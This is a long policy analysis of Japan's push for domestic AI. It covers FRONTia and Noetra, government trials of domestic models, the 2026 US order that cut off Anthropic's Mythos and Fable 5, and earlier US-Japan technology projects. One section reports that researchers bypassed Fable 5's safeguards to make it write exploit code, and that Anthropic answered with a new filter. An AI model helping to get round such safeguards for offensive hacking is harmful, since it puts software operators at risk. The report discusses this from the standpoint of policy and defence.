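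Fugu did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 on some planning, coding and testing tasks, according to Sakana's own results, which Asia Times reported in the summer. By one assessment, however, it could cost up to five times as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and it was much slower. The American companies have since released newer models. Fugu could lose some of its best components if the US government restricted foreign access to them, although Sakana could replace them with downloaded models.

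An earlier case shows that a high score on a Japanese test can prove little. With public money in 2023 and 2024, a Preferred Networks subsidiary built a 100-billion-parameter model and tested the early training of a one-trillion-parameter model. NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築* reports that the smaller model beat the versions of GPT, Claude and Llama in the comparison on Jaster, a set of Japanese language tests. Yet two years later Japan still had no frontier laboratory. Jaster mainly measures language skills, where good Japanese data gives a developer an advantage. Its scores give little indication of whether a model can complete a long programming task or find weaknesses in a power company's software.

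None of these results shows how Japanese models compare with the best Chinese ones. That comparison will matter in robotics because Chinese manufacturers are among Japan's main competitors there.

Preferred Networks is perhaps the Japanese developer best prepared for a cut-off. It designs its own AI processors, MN-Core, and uses them in a cloud service. In June it agreed to develop AI for defence and infrastructure with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Japan's largest defence contractor. It also reportedly sells PLaMo 3.0 Prime for less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and other foreign companies. A low price could win customers for routine work in Japanese, but it does not make the model a substitute for a frontier model in cyber defence.

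Sakana is now trying to reduce its dependence on other laboratories. It plans to release a small version of Sawara in early 2027 and a larger one later, according to Faisal (2026) in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*. *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that the small version is for customers' own computers and that training from scratch would give Sakana control over its data and methods. Sakana had been successfully adapting foreign models, but it valued independence enough to take on the most expensive part of the work.

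### The government as a customer

The Japanese government is also testing domestic models in GENAI, the AI service for its employees. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a plan to test models from five companies. Three of the models, NTT's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and Preferred Networks' PLaMo 2.0 Prime, were to run on Sakura's cloud. It is the only Japanese-developed cloud service the government has approved, and this was its first official use.

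The agency scheduled several rounds of tests for September to November 2026. Employees in several ministries would compare answers from domestic models and models already in the service, without knowing which model produced each one, and choose the answer they preferred. Hiding the names helps prevent loyalty to Japanese companies from affecting the choice. But employees may prefer a polite, fluent answer to a more accurate one, and short chats do not test how well a model handles long or difficult tasks.

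The results will help the agency decide what to buy from the next fiscal year. The agency says it wants to create steady demand for Japanese AI, so a domestic model may not have to be the best to get a contract. This could be worth the cost if it gives developers revenue and feedback while keeping a replacement ready, but not if ministries pay for models that their employees avoid.

Local governments are another market for Japanese models. In October, NTT West and the city of Ibaraki, in Osaka Prefecture, announced a trial of what they call a "purely domestic" private model for administrative work in schools, according to クラウド Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026). Schools hold sensitive information about children but rarely need a frontier model, so Japan can replace foreign AI fairly easily in this kind of work.

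### Which parts are sovereign?

Noetra and its partners call their work sovereign AI. Strictly, the term means AI that a state can keep running under its own control if foreign suppliers withdraw. The table gives rough judgements of how six parts of the system would be affected if American companies stopped all sales, services and support.

| Part | Under Japanese control | Main foreign dependence | After an American withdrawal |
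|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines already installed, and Preferred Networks' own designs | Nvidia chips and software | Existing chips run for years, but expansion nearly stops |
| Cloud | Sakura, SoftBank and KDDI data centres | American servers and network equipment | Keeps working, with harder repairs |
| Weights | Domestic models and downloaded copies | Foreign starting points and licences | Copies keep working, but improvements stop for some |
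| Data | Records from Japanese factories, hospitals and infrastructure | Foreign text, images and data tools | Mostly unaffected |
| Staff | Engineers from Noetra's member companies | Researchers at foreign universities | Core team remains, but some research suffers |
| Electricity | Japanese power stations and grid | Imported fuel | Keeps working unless fuel supplies fail too |

Chips are the weakest part of Japan's domestic AI capacity. If Japan could not replace failed chips, and a hypothetical 5 per cent failed each year, 86 per cent of those installed would still work after three years. They would fall behind newer American chips much faster than they wore out. A withdrawal of American supply in 2029 would leave Noetra with an ageing but useful platform, while one in early 2027 could mean that Nvidia never delivered it. Preferred Networks plans new processors for 2027, but it would still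 need a factory to make them, and Noetra would have to rewrite much of its software to use them.

Weights are safer because Japan could continue to use Namazu Small even if Nvidia never published another model, although its licence might cause legal problems. In a project summary, *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, NEDO promises to release the project's trained weights within Japan before the project ends. Hospitals and manufacturers could then keep copies on their own machines and would no longer depend on Noetra either.

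Noetra's main team comes from companies and institutes in Japan. Two of the five directors of AIST's research programme, Shinji Watanabe and Graham Neubig, work at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania. Losing them would hurt research on speech and AI agents but would not stop Noetra from training models. NEDO doubts that purely Japanese research could keep up and calls for international partnerships.

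Electricity supply is more of a problem for Japan as a whole than for this project. A 140-megawatt data centre running at full capacity all year would use about 1.2 terawatt-hours, around 0.1 per cent of Japan's consumption. NEDO worries more that foreign companies design models for countries with more energy, which could leave Japan with AI that uses more power than the country can easily supply.

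By this test, Japan could keep a fair amount of AI running after a withdrawal but would struggle to improve it. In the formula for joining an American project, FRONTia would therefore raise L, what Japan has left after a cut-off, but the gain would shrink each year as the chips aged. IDC describes the arrangement as between full independence and outright subordination, with Nvidia controlling the computing technology while Japan tries to keep ownership of its data and models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the project's whole computing platform, said at the launch event that Japan should not outsource its "national intellectual capital" (GENIAC, 2026).

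### A rival, insurance or a speciality

Japan seems to be focusing on AI for factories rather than on a rival to the leading American models, although some official language suggests a larger ambition. According to *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*, METI hopes that FRONTia will help the country catch up with the United States and China in AI that controls robots, and The Nation reported an aim of overtaking American and Chinese firms. But Asia Times says that Noetra does not intend to compete with OpenAI in general-purpose AI, and the Nikkei report explains that Japan chose factories because it was finding it ever harder to catch up in the most advanced models, such as those for cyber defence. The budget and the 2028 opening date fit this more modest aim, since a frontier competitor would need far more money and a much earlier start.

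A more plausible purpose is insurance against losing access to foreign AI. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warned that a factory's production lines could stop if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the AI controlling them. NEDO also worries that foreign models may not remain available. FRONTia would protect Japanese factories fairly well, since they could run Noetra's weights themselves. It would do less for ministries or banks that needed a frontier model, and the first language model may be too weak to help them much.

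Downloading the best open-weight models and keeping enough computers to run them would give Japan some insurance, and would be less expensive than training its own models. This would work for many office tasks. However, Chinese laboratories publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Japanese government would hesitate to use those in defence or the power grid. American companies could also stop publishing their weights. Training models at home preserves the skills needed to build a replacement, and Japan would need years to recover those skills if it let them lapse.

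The project's design best fits the third purpose, a speciality that other countries need. The government argues in a briefing for an official working group, 内閣府・経済産業省's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), that competition in AI is shifting from scale to the use of data from real workplaces. Japan has long experience with robots and large amounts of factory data. Officials also hope to use records from elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which few other countries could match. They want 10 million AI robots at work in Japan by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

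This strategy depends on companies sharing information that they normally keep from one another. A robot maker may not want its competitors to benefit from its records of how machines fail. IDC warns that the 44 investors might withhold their most useful data, or each demand a model suited to its own products, with a result that suits nobody. Noetra would have to decide who can see the data, where to store it and whose needs come first, which may be harder than training the model.

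Nvidia could also weaken Japan's claim to a speciality, because it publishes its own models for robots. IDC reports that Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed in July to building on them. All three have also invested in Noetra, which may be a sensible way to keep their options open. But if Nvidia's models turn out better, Japanese factory data could improve an American product, and Japan could make robots that the world wants without controlling the AI inside them.

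How Noetra releases its models will also affect their bargaining value. If anyone could download them, Japan could not withhold them from an American AGI project. Releasing them only to Japanese companies would preserve some leverage, though copies might leak. The factory data may be worth more in negotiations than the models, because Japan can keep producing it and other countries cannot easily copy it. An American project would need that data only if it were building AI to run factories and robots, and it could also seek similar data in South Korea, Germany or the United States.

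FRONTia's budget is good evidence that the government wants Japanese companies to control some of their own AI. It does not show how much the government would give up for that control, because the same spending also supports manufacturers, helps with labour shortages and creates work for engineers. The full 1 trillion yen is also not certain, since each annual review could end the project. The government has committed about 2.6 times as much to Rapidus, which suggests that it cares more about chips than models, or simply that factories cost more. If an American company offered Japanese factories a better robot model at a low price, continuing to pay for Noetra would be much stronger evidence that the government valued independence for its own sake.

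## How Japan gained and lost access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026

Domestic models would be most valuable to Japan if it lost access to American ones, as it did for a few weeks in June 2026. The Japanese government and several banks had just gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Then a US order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models worldwide.

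The best evidence of Japan's side comes from Satsuki Katayama, the minister for both finance and financial services, who negotiated with Washington. The Financial Services Agency published translated excerpts of her remarks in a series of transcripts, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). She was speaking in public and had reason to reassure the banks, so the transcripts are more reliable on dates and requests than on how worried the government was.

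### How Japan gained access

Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April and at first limited it to about 50 organisations, including large American technology companies. They used it for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing. A bank in the programme could look for weaknesses in its own software and repair them before criminals found them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because criminals could use it to search the same software for a way in.

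On 24 April, Katayama met the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the country's three largest banks, and told them the threat was "already upon us". On 12 May, she told US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was visiting Tokyo, that allies should respond together, and he agreed, according to the Financial Services Agency. The US Treasury had been working out protocols with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Katayama expected Washington to share what it had learned. She thought China might develop similar capabilities within six months or a year.

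Officials from the three banks also met Bessent that day. The American side signalled that it would consider their request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In the Financial Services Agency's transcript of 22 May, Katayama said Bessent had promised her that the Japanese government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks, and that he had repeated this intention to Prime Minister Takaichi. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) dates the promise to the meeting on 12 May.

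Japan pursued the same aim through other channels. On 15 May, an Anthropic executive told the ruling party's cybersecurity chief, Masaaki Taira, that the company hoped to cooperate fully, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. Three days later, at a G7 meeting in Paris, Katayama argued that like-minded countries should all have access to frontier models. In remarks published by the Financial Services Agency, she said that no country was particularly negative about the idea and that the discussion had touched on working through the G7 and, in some cases, the Five Eyes. Japan belongs to the G7 but not the Five Eyes, so the choice of group could decide whether it was included.

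The two weeks passed without access to Mythos, but on 29 May Katayama announced that certain Japanese financial institutions could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber under an arrangement coordinated with the US government. Asked about Mythos, she replied that "when they say two weeks, it sometimes turns into four weeks". According to the Financial Services Agency, she suggested that Washington might still be settling a planned executive order on AI and Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and that dispute may have delayed Japan's access.

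Japan gained access on 2 June, three weeks after the meeting with Bessent. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reported that Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several financial institutions. Katayama thanked Bessent and said the delay had been short enough to show good faith, according to the Financial Services Agency. Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, welcomed the decision to give like-minded nations access. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), the government did not say whether any Japanese companies outside finance had gained access, although it counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure.

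Katayama credited Japan's access to her agreement with Bessent, which did come first. But Anthropic admitted organisations from many countries at once, so Japan might have been included without her efforts. The negotiations show more clearly that Tokyo treated access to a commercial model as a matter between governments, important enough to raise with the prime minister and the G7.

### The order of 12 June

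On 9 June, Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, which was early Saturday morning in Tokyo. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison, a software developer, lost access to Fable 5 during an automated test about four and a half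 hours after the order arrived.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The department usually controls exports through published lists of goods and technologies. A requirement imposed by letter applies immediately, and the department doesn't have to consult the public or warn other governments.

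Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep American products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm finds some factual basis for concern about those services, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for applying the regulation to all foreigners worldwide.

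Lutnick also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export", because that person might take the knowledge home. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question counts as such a release, since the user never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on a very large number of answers, but the essay finds this unconvincing because the rules already exempt a similar case. A company may share the machine-readable form of a program with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the original code.

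An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department ended the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. For an ally, how quickly the order took effect matters at least as much as whether it was legal, since Anthropic complied within hours and the lawsuit came eleven days after the order.

The June order did not exempt Japan. The United States had exempted Japan when it extended its controls on chipmaking equipment in 2024, because Japan enforced comparable rules. Japan had no equivalent rules for AI models, and the June order applied to its finance ministry as it did to a Chinese company.

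### Which version Japan was using

The ministers usually just said "Mythos", but two versions existed by the time of the order, and it covered only one. The version Anthropic unveiled in April was Mythos Preview.

Japan almost certainly got access to Mythos Preview, because Mythos 5 came out a week after Japan joined the programme. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* also supports this, as it puts the users of Mythos Preview at roughly 200 organisations, which matches the original 50 plus the 150 that joined on 2 June. Some Japanese users may have moved to Mythos 5 after 9 June, but there is no public record of this.

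| Model | Who could use it before the order | Covered by the order? | Effect on Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 200 selected organisations | Not mentioned | Probably lost in practice |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of selected partners | Yes | Unavailable, whether or not Japan had started using it |
| Fable 5 | The general public | Yes | Unavailable to all Japanese users until 1 July |

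The order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, confirmed that they still had access to Mythos Preview. But the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had been invited to join Glasswing before the order, learned that it would not get it.

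Japan seems to have been treated more like ENISA than like Cisco. On 24 June, Katayama listed the tools available to the three largest banks and said that Mythos was "currently suspended", according to the Financial Services Agency. She might have meant only Mythos 5, but she was trying to show that the banks had several options, so she would probably have mentioned the earlier version if they were still using it.

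If this reading is right, Japan lost access to a model that the order did not cover. Anthropic may have been cautious about foreign users while it negotiated with the US government, or officials may have asked it to be. Either way, a foreign partner can't tell from the wording of a US order which models it will be able to use.

The practical loss was small. Japan had been in the programme for ten days and was still setting up a testing environment. The banks could keep using OpenAI's model, and on 24 June Google agreed to let the three largest use CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws in code and writes fixes. Japanese companies and individuals also lost access to Fable 5, but it had been on sale for only three days and they could still use Anthropic's older models.

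### What Katayama asked for

Katayama gave her fullest response on 16 June, during the G7 summit in Evian, France. She said that Japan had started testing earlier than most countries and that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" at that stage.

She was more concerned that Anthropic had released the new models at all. Three days of worldwide use might have helped attackers, and Washington had not yet given Japan a precise official explanation of the risk. She said the United States should provide one, and that Japan had to assume the worst until then. Her main practical proposal was to speed up testing with a second, unnamed company, probably OpenAI, whose chief technology officer was in Japan that day.

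Katayama also came close to stating a condition for future cooperation. According to the Financial Services Agency's record, she said that if the US government had authority over what information companies disclosed and how, it would be enough for Japan to be treated "on a most-favored basis". In trade agreements, this phrase means treatment as good as that given to any other foreign country, but not equality with domestic companies. She was therefore willing to let Americans learn things first, provided that Britain or France did not learn them before Japan. Her answer was improvised and concerned information, so it is weak evidence of a considered position on access to models, but it is one of the few public statements by a Japanese minister of what treatment from Washington would be acceptable.

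Eight days later, she praised Google because it has data centres in Japan, so banks would not have to send their source code abroad, and because it promised not to store customers' data or train models on it. These terms would protect Japanese secrets but would not prevent another American order from cutting off access. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same export law, and OpenAI limited the release of its next model that same week at the administration's request.

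### Washington's reasons

The US government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that the government had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

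Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so any subscriber might be able to use them if the safeguards failed. The government could reverse a mistaken suspension, but nobody could recall an attack method after criminals had learned it. Officials with incomplete evidence therefore had good reason to stop access before investigating. Katayama's worry about the three-day release suggests that Tokyo partly shared their view.

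The evidence was weaker than the government's reaction suggested. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case, the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 write code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government is not known to have published that evaluation.

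The case for suspending Fable 5 was also stronger than the case for keeping Mythos 5 from approved foreign partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 was meant to have fewer safeguards, and its users were organisations Anthropic had selected for defensive work. The government's wish to protect American systems before foreign ones better explains the wider ban. An official who saw each new user as a possible source of leaks might reasonably have wanted to repair American systems before Japanese banks got the model, but those banks faced the same attackers while they waited.

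### How access returned

The Commerce Department restored access in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June, it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A Japanese engineer at one of these organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 while the Japanese government was still waiting for access.

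The department lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. A licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

The date when Japanese organisations regained Mythos is less clear. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more American and international partners. In an update the next day, it said access to both models was restored, but did not mention Japan or any other country. By then the law no longer prevented Anthropic from serving Japanese users, though the company was still consulting Washington about them.

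All the known conditions applied to Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the US government early access to important new models, warn it about serious attempts to bypass safeguards, and provide computing power for government research.

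Allied governments received no such promises. Anthropic said it hoped its work with the US government might become a template for global coordination, but this gave Japan no right to test a model or receive a warning. The US government did not publicly promise to consult allies before issuing another order, to exempt approved foreign users, or to restore their access by a set date. Kessler told Congress that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" if a company released a model without following the voluntary review process. He expected the government to write more rules for frontier models, which might make its decisions more predictable, but he described no protection for allies.

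### Talks with France, India and Germany

In the months after the order, Japan expanded its talks on AI with other countries, though much of this work had begun earlier. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, linked the expansion to a wish to rely less on leading American and Chinese companies and to promote Japanese ones abroad. In its report, published by the South China Morning Post as *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), Kyodo wrote that the American restriction had also highlighted the risks of foreign AI.

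| Partner | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| India | The two governments began a framework for talks in April | In early July, their leaders agreed to hold regular talks and cooperate on data centres and chips |
| France | The leaders agreed on 1 April to set up a dialogue | Senior officials held the first meeting in Paris on 19 June |
| Germany | No similar dialogue known | On 28 October, the leaders agreed to start one |

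The order did not cause the dialogues with India and France. The first French meeting took place only a week after the order, and governments rarely arrange formal talks so quickly. SoftBank and the AI developer Sakana AI attended, which fits the aim of finding foreign customers and partners for Japanese companies. The order may have made the discussions more urgent or changed their agenda, but there is no public record of either.

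Japan's agreement with Germany is more likely to be a consequence because it came four months later, but the two governments presented it as part of wider cooperation on technology. They also agreed to coordinate on the AI summit that Takaichi wants to hold in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*. Her government had been working on that summit since December 2025.

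Japan's domestic policy followed a similar pattern, since the main ideas of the revised AI Basic Plan and the plan for Noetra's models both predate the order. Sakana presented its Fugu system as an alternative to the suspended models while the ban was still in force (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Two weeks would be very little time to develop such a product, so the company was probably using the news to sell something it had already built.

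The order therefore seems to have strengthened a policy Japan had already chosen. It gave officials a concrete example to cite in budget and purchasing debates, and made it harder to dismiss fears of a cut-off as theoretical. However, the talks do not provide a replacement for Mythos, and nothing announced with the three countries includes joint training of a frontier model.

### Access, voice and notice

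Bessent promised access, but Lutnick issued the order that interrupted it. Katayama had built a good relationship with the US Treasury, which did not control export licences. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The officials who deal most with allies may therefore have no chance to object. If Japan wanted secure access to an American AGI project, it would need a commitment from the whole US government, because one cabinet member's promise does not bind other departments.

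Katayama could raise concerns with Bessent and at the G7, but Japan had no formal say in the decision. By 24 June, Bessent had told her that the service would resume soon, and it did. This consultation was useful but weak, since she learned what Washington expected to do but had no known power to change it.

Japan also got little notice. On 29 May, Katayama said that Anthropic had not informed her government of its plans for a general release, although Japan was then waiting for restricted access to the same technology. There is no sign that Washington warned Tokyo about the order that came two weeks later. Japanese negotiators might see advance notice as a fairly modest request, because it would not let Japan delay an American decision. Washington could still refuse on the grounds that a warning might leak and prompt a rush to use a model before access ended.

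In the formula for joining an American project, the case should only moderately lower Japan's estimate of the chance that access lasts, because the order ended after 18 days and Washington restored access without publicly demanding anything from Japan. A government that relied on AI to run a power grid would be much less tolerant of an 18-day interruption than one still preparing its tests.

### How far the comparison goes

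American customers also lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign nationals. The shutdown was therefore not a deliberate attempt to put pressure on Japan, and domestic complaints gave Washington a strong reason to end it quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find out which of their users were foreign nationals, in case of future controls. If AI suppliers learn to identify these users reliably, Washington could cut them off without affecting American voters and businesses, and such an order might last much longer.

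The dispute also concerned a particular cyber risk, which Anthropic could reduce with a better filter. A restriction meant to preserve America's lead in AGI would have no similar technical fix, and Washington might keep it as long as the lead mattered. But Japan would probably have more warning of a lasting policy than of an emergency order.

Finally, Japan was one of many users of a company's product. It had not helped pay for Mythos, sent researchers to build it or signed an agreement that gave it rights. A founding member of an international project might have done all three and have formal procedures for disputes. Katayama's restraint in June is therefore weak evidence that Tokyo would accept the same treatment as a member that had come to depend on the project's results.

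## Terms Japan accepted or refused in earlier joint technology projects

Japan used Mythos only as a customer. It was a partner, or was negotiating to become one, in five earlier projects, and these give a better idea of what it asks for when it has something to contribute. Four were with the United States and concerned missile defence, a fighter aircraft, nuclear fuel and a space station. In the fifth, Japan rejected an American-led design and joined Britain and Italy.

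### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles, including from space. In March 1985 his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, invited American allies to take part. The United States had already chosen the goal and mainly wanted help reaching it, as it probably would in an AGI project.

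In July 1985 President François Mitterrand of France told Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone that France might consider helping to shape the strategy behind the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but could not join merely to carry it out, according to 瀬川 (2015), in *日本のSDI研究参加をめぐる政策決定過程*, a history of Japan's decision. Nakasone was willing to consider the lesser role. Before the G7 summit that May, he had given Reagan five principles, including that SDI should not seek one-sided superiority and should respect the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan agreed, and the summit's chair drew on the principles in his closing summary, so Japan influenced how the allies described the programme, though it had no control over the research.

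Tokyo took more than two years to join. The foreign ministry did not want Japan to be the first advanced country to accept, so it watched what Britain and West Germany did. Japanese officials also made three trips to the United States to study the research. On the last trip, their hosts revealed little because Japan had not yet committed. An ally deciding whether to join a secret AI project could easily have the same problem.

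Japan wanted to publish the agreement, let its companies use the results of their research, and avoid passing a new secrecy law. It also wanted the United States to treat Japanese and American companies equally. The United States accepted Japan's existing secrecy laws but refused equal treatment for Japanese companies. It let Japan publish the main agreement, which Britain and West Germany had not been able to do, but the details went into a confidential memorandum.

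Under the agreement of 21 July 1987, the two governments would "endeavor" to let each other's companies compete for contracts on equal terms. They promised "fair and equitable treatment" for information the companies produced. Each government had to consult if the other asked, and either could leave on six months' notice. 瀬川 concludes that Japanese companies gained the right to use results even when the US government owned the intellectual property. The strength of this right is hard to judge because, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Japan OK ‘Star Wars’ Pact* (1987), classified arrangements governed the use of results.

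The companies seem to have gained little from SDI itself. Boyd reported in *Japan Struggles to Fit Into Agreement on SDI* that the scope of Japan's participation was still unclear four months after the signing. The Heritage Foundation's *Growing Allied Role in SDI Research* (1988) put the total for all allied contracts at just over $125 million, when SDI cost more than $3 billion a year. A group led by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries later won a contract to study missile defence in the western Pacific.

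Japan's main reason for joining the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was probably political. Its leaders said privately that refusing would amount to repudiating defence commitments to Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). This makes SDI good evidence that Japan will join an American project on modest terms to protect the alliance. But joining committed Japan to very little, since the government promised no money and let each company decide whether to take part.

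### The FS-X fighter

Japan was in a stronger position when it planned the FS-X, a replacement for its ageing F-1 fighters. In 1985 the defence agency's research institute announced that Japan could develop an advanced fighter, apart from the engine, for about $1 billion. The US government wanted Japan to use an American aircraft instead, and trade friction added to the pressure. In October 1987 Japan agreed to develop a modified version of the American F-16.

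The fullest account of the terms is *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995), from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for the US Congress. Under a memorandum of November 1988, Japan paid for development and had the final say on the aircraft's design, schedule and cost. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was the main contractor. American companies were to receive work worth 40 per cent of the development budget, and most of that work went to the maker of the F-16.

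The deal met opposition within months. The Defense and State departments had negotiated it without asking for the Commerce Department's views, as GAO (1989) told Congress, and many members of Congress feared that the United States was helping a competitor build an aircraft industry. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in February 1989, and Japan then accepted "clarifications" that also gave American companies about 40 per cent of any production work and increased the protection of American technology. A further dispute, over American access to Japanese technology, lasted until February 1990. Japan had a similar problem with Mythos in 2026, when the Treasury's promise of access did not bind the Commerce Department.

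The agreements also covered who owned improvements to a borrowed design. The United States could have any technology that Japan developed essentially from American data for free, but had to pay for technology that was Japan's own. The two governments agreed that five technologies were Japanese, including the radar and the radar-absorbing material. In December 1993 Japan claimed 12 more items, but Washington accepted only four. A Japanese laboratory that improved an American AI model could face the same dispute, and ownership would be even harder to trace because training changes the whole model at once.

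Washington refused to share the F-16's flight-control software. The FS-X fighter was unstable by design, which made it agile, but it could fly safely only if a computer constantly adjusted its control surfaces. American officials said Japan could have the software only if the F-16's manufacturer developed the FS-X version in the United States, with minimal Japanese participation, so Japan decided to write its own.

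American engineers doubted that Japan could develop the software. In October 1993 the US Air Force offered to test it on its own aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly replied that they did not need help. The first prototype flew in October 1995, about two years late, though the earlier disputes had also contributed to the delay. Japan had already tested computerised flight controls on an experimental jet in the 1980s. Without that experience, the refusal might have stopped the project.

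The estimated development cost rose by about 70 per cent in five years, from 165 billion to 280 billion yen. Japan's control of the budget gave it leverage over the contractors. A Japanese official warned that the project could end if they did not keep to a spending limit, and the American manufacturer agreed to reduce its tasks. Japan approved 130 of the aircraft, which it renamed the F-2, but bought only 94.

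American companies received about $1.2 billion of development work under the arrangement, according to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997), and expected up to $4.1 billion from production. FlightGlobal reported that the two governments argued over what counted towards the 40 per cent, including whether to count the cost of raw materials. The development share also applied only to the Japanese government's budget, and at least one Japanese company spent more than the government paid it. If the budget were 100 and Japanese companies added 20 of their own, a 40 per cent share of the budget would be only a third of total spending. A percentage share of an AI project could cause similar arguments unless the agreement defined exactly what the share covered.

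Japanese engineers on the FS-X project learned to design a fighter and make its systems work together, and GAO expected this experience to make independent Japanese projects more likely. Japan had accepted an American design it did not want and paid for all the development, but it still used the project to become less dependent on the United States. US officials may remember this if Japan asks for its researchers to help train American models.

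### The 1988 nuclear agreement

Japan's nuclear power stations relied heavily on American enriched uranium. Japan wanted to reprocess the used fuel, which means separating out the plutonium so that reactors can use it again. Because plutonium can also be used in bombs, a 1968 agreement allowed Japan to reprocess the fuel it had bought from the United States only if both governments decided that safeguards would work, which in practice gave the US government a veto.

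The veto first caused Japan trouble in 1977, when its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, was ready to open. President Jimmy Carter had just adopted a strict policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and his administration objected, wanting the plant to produce a mixture of plutonium and uranium instead of pure plutonium. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda reportedly compared this to demanding cider from a machine built to make beer. The story appears in *日米原子力協定（一九八八年）の成立経緯と今後の問題点* (2014), a history by Tetsuya Endo, a diplomat who worked on the later negotiations.

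The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, urged Carter to compromise. He argued that it would look bad to let Britain, France and West Germany reprocess fuel while showing distrust of Japan, according to The Japan Times (2003). That September, the United States let the plant open, but only for two years and 99 tonnes of fuel, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

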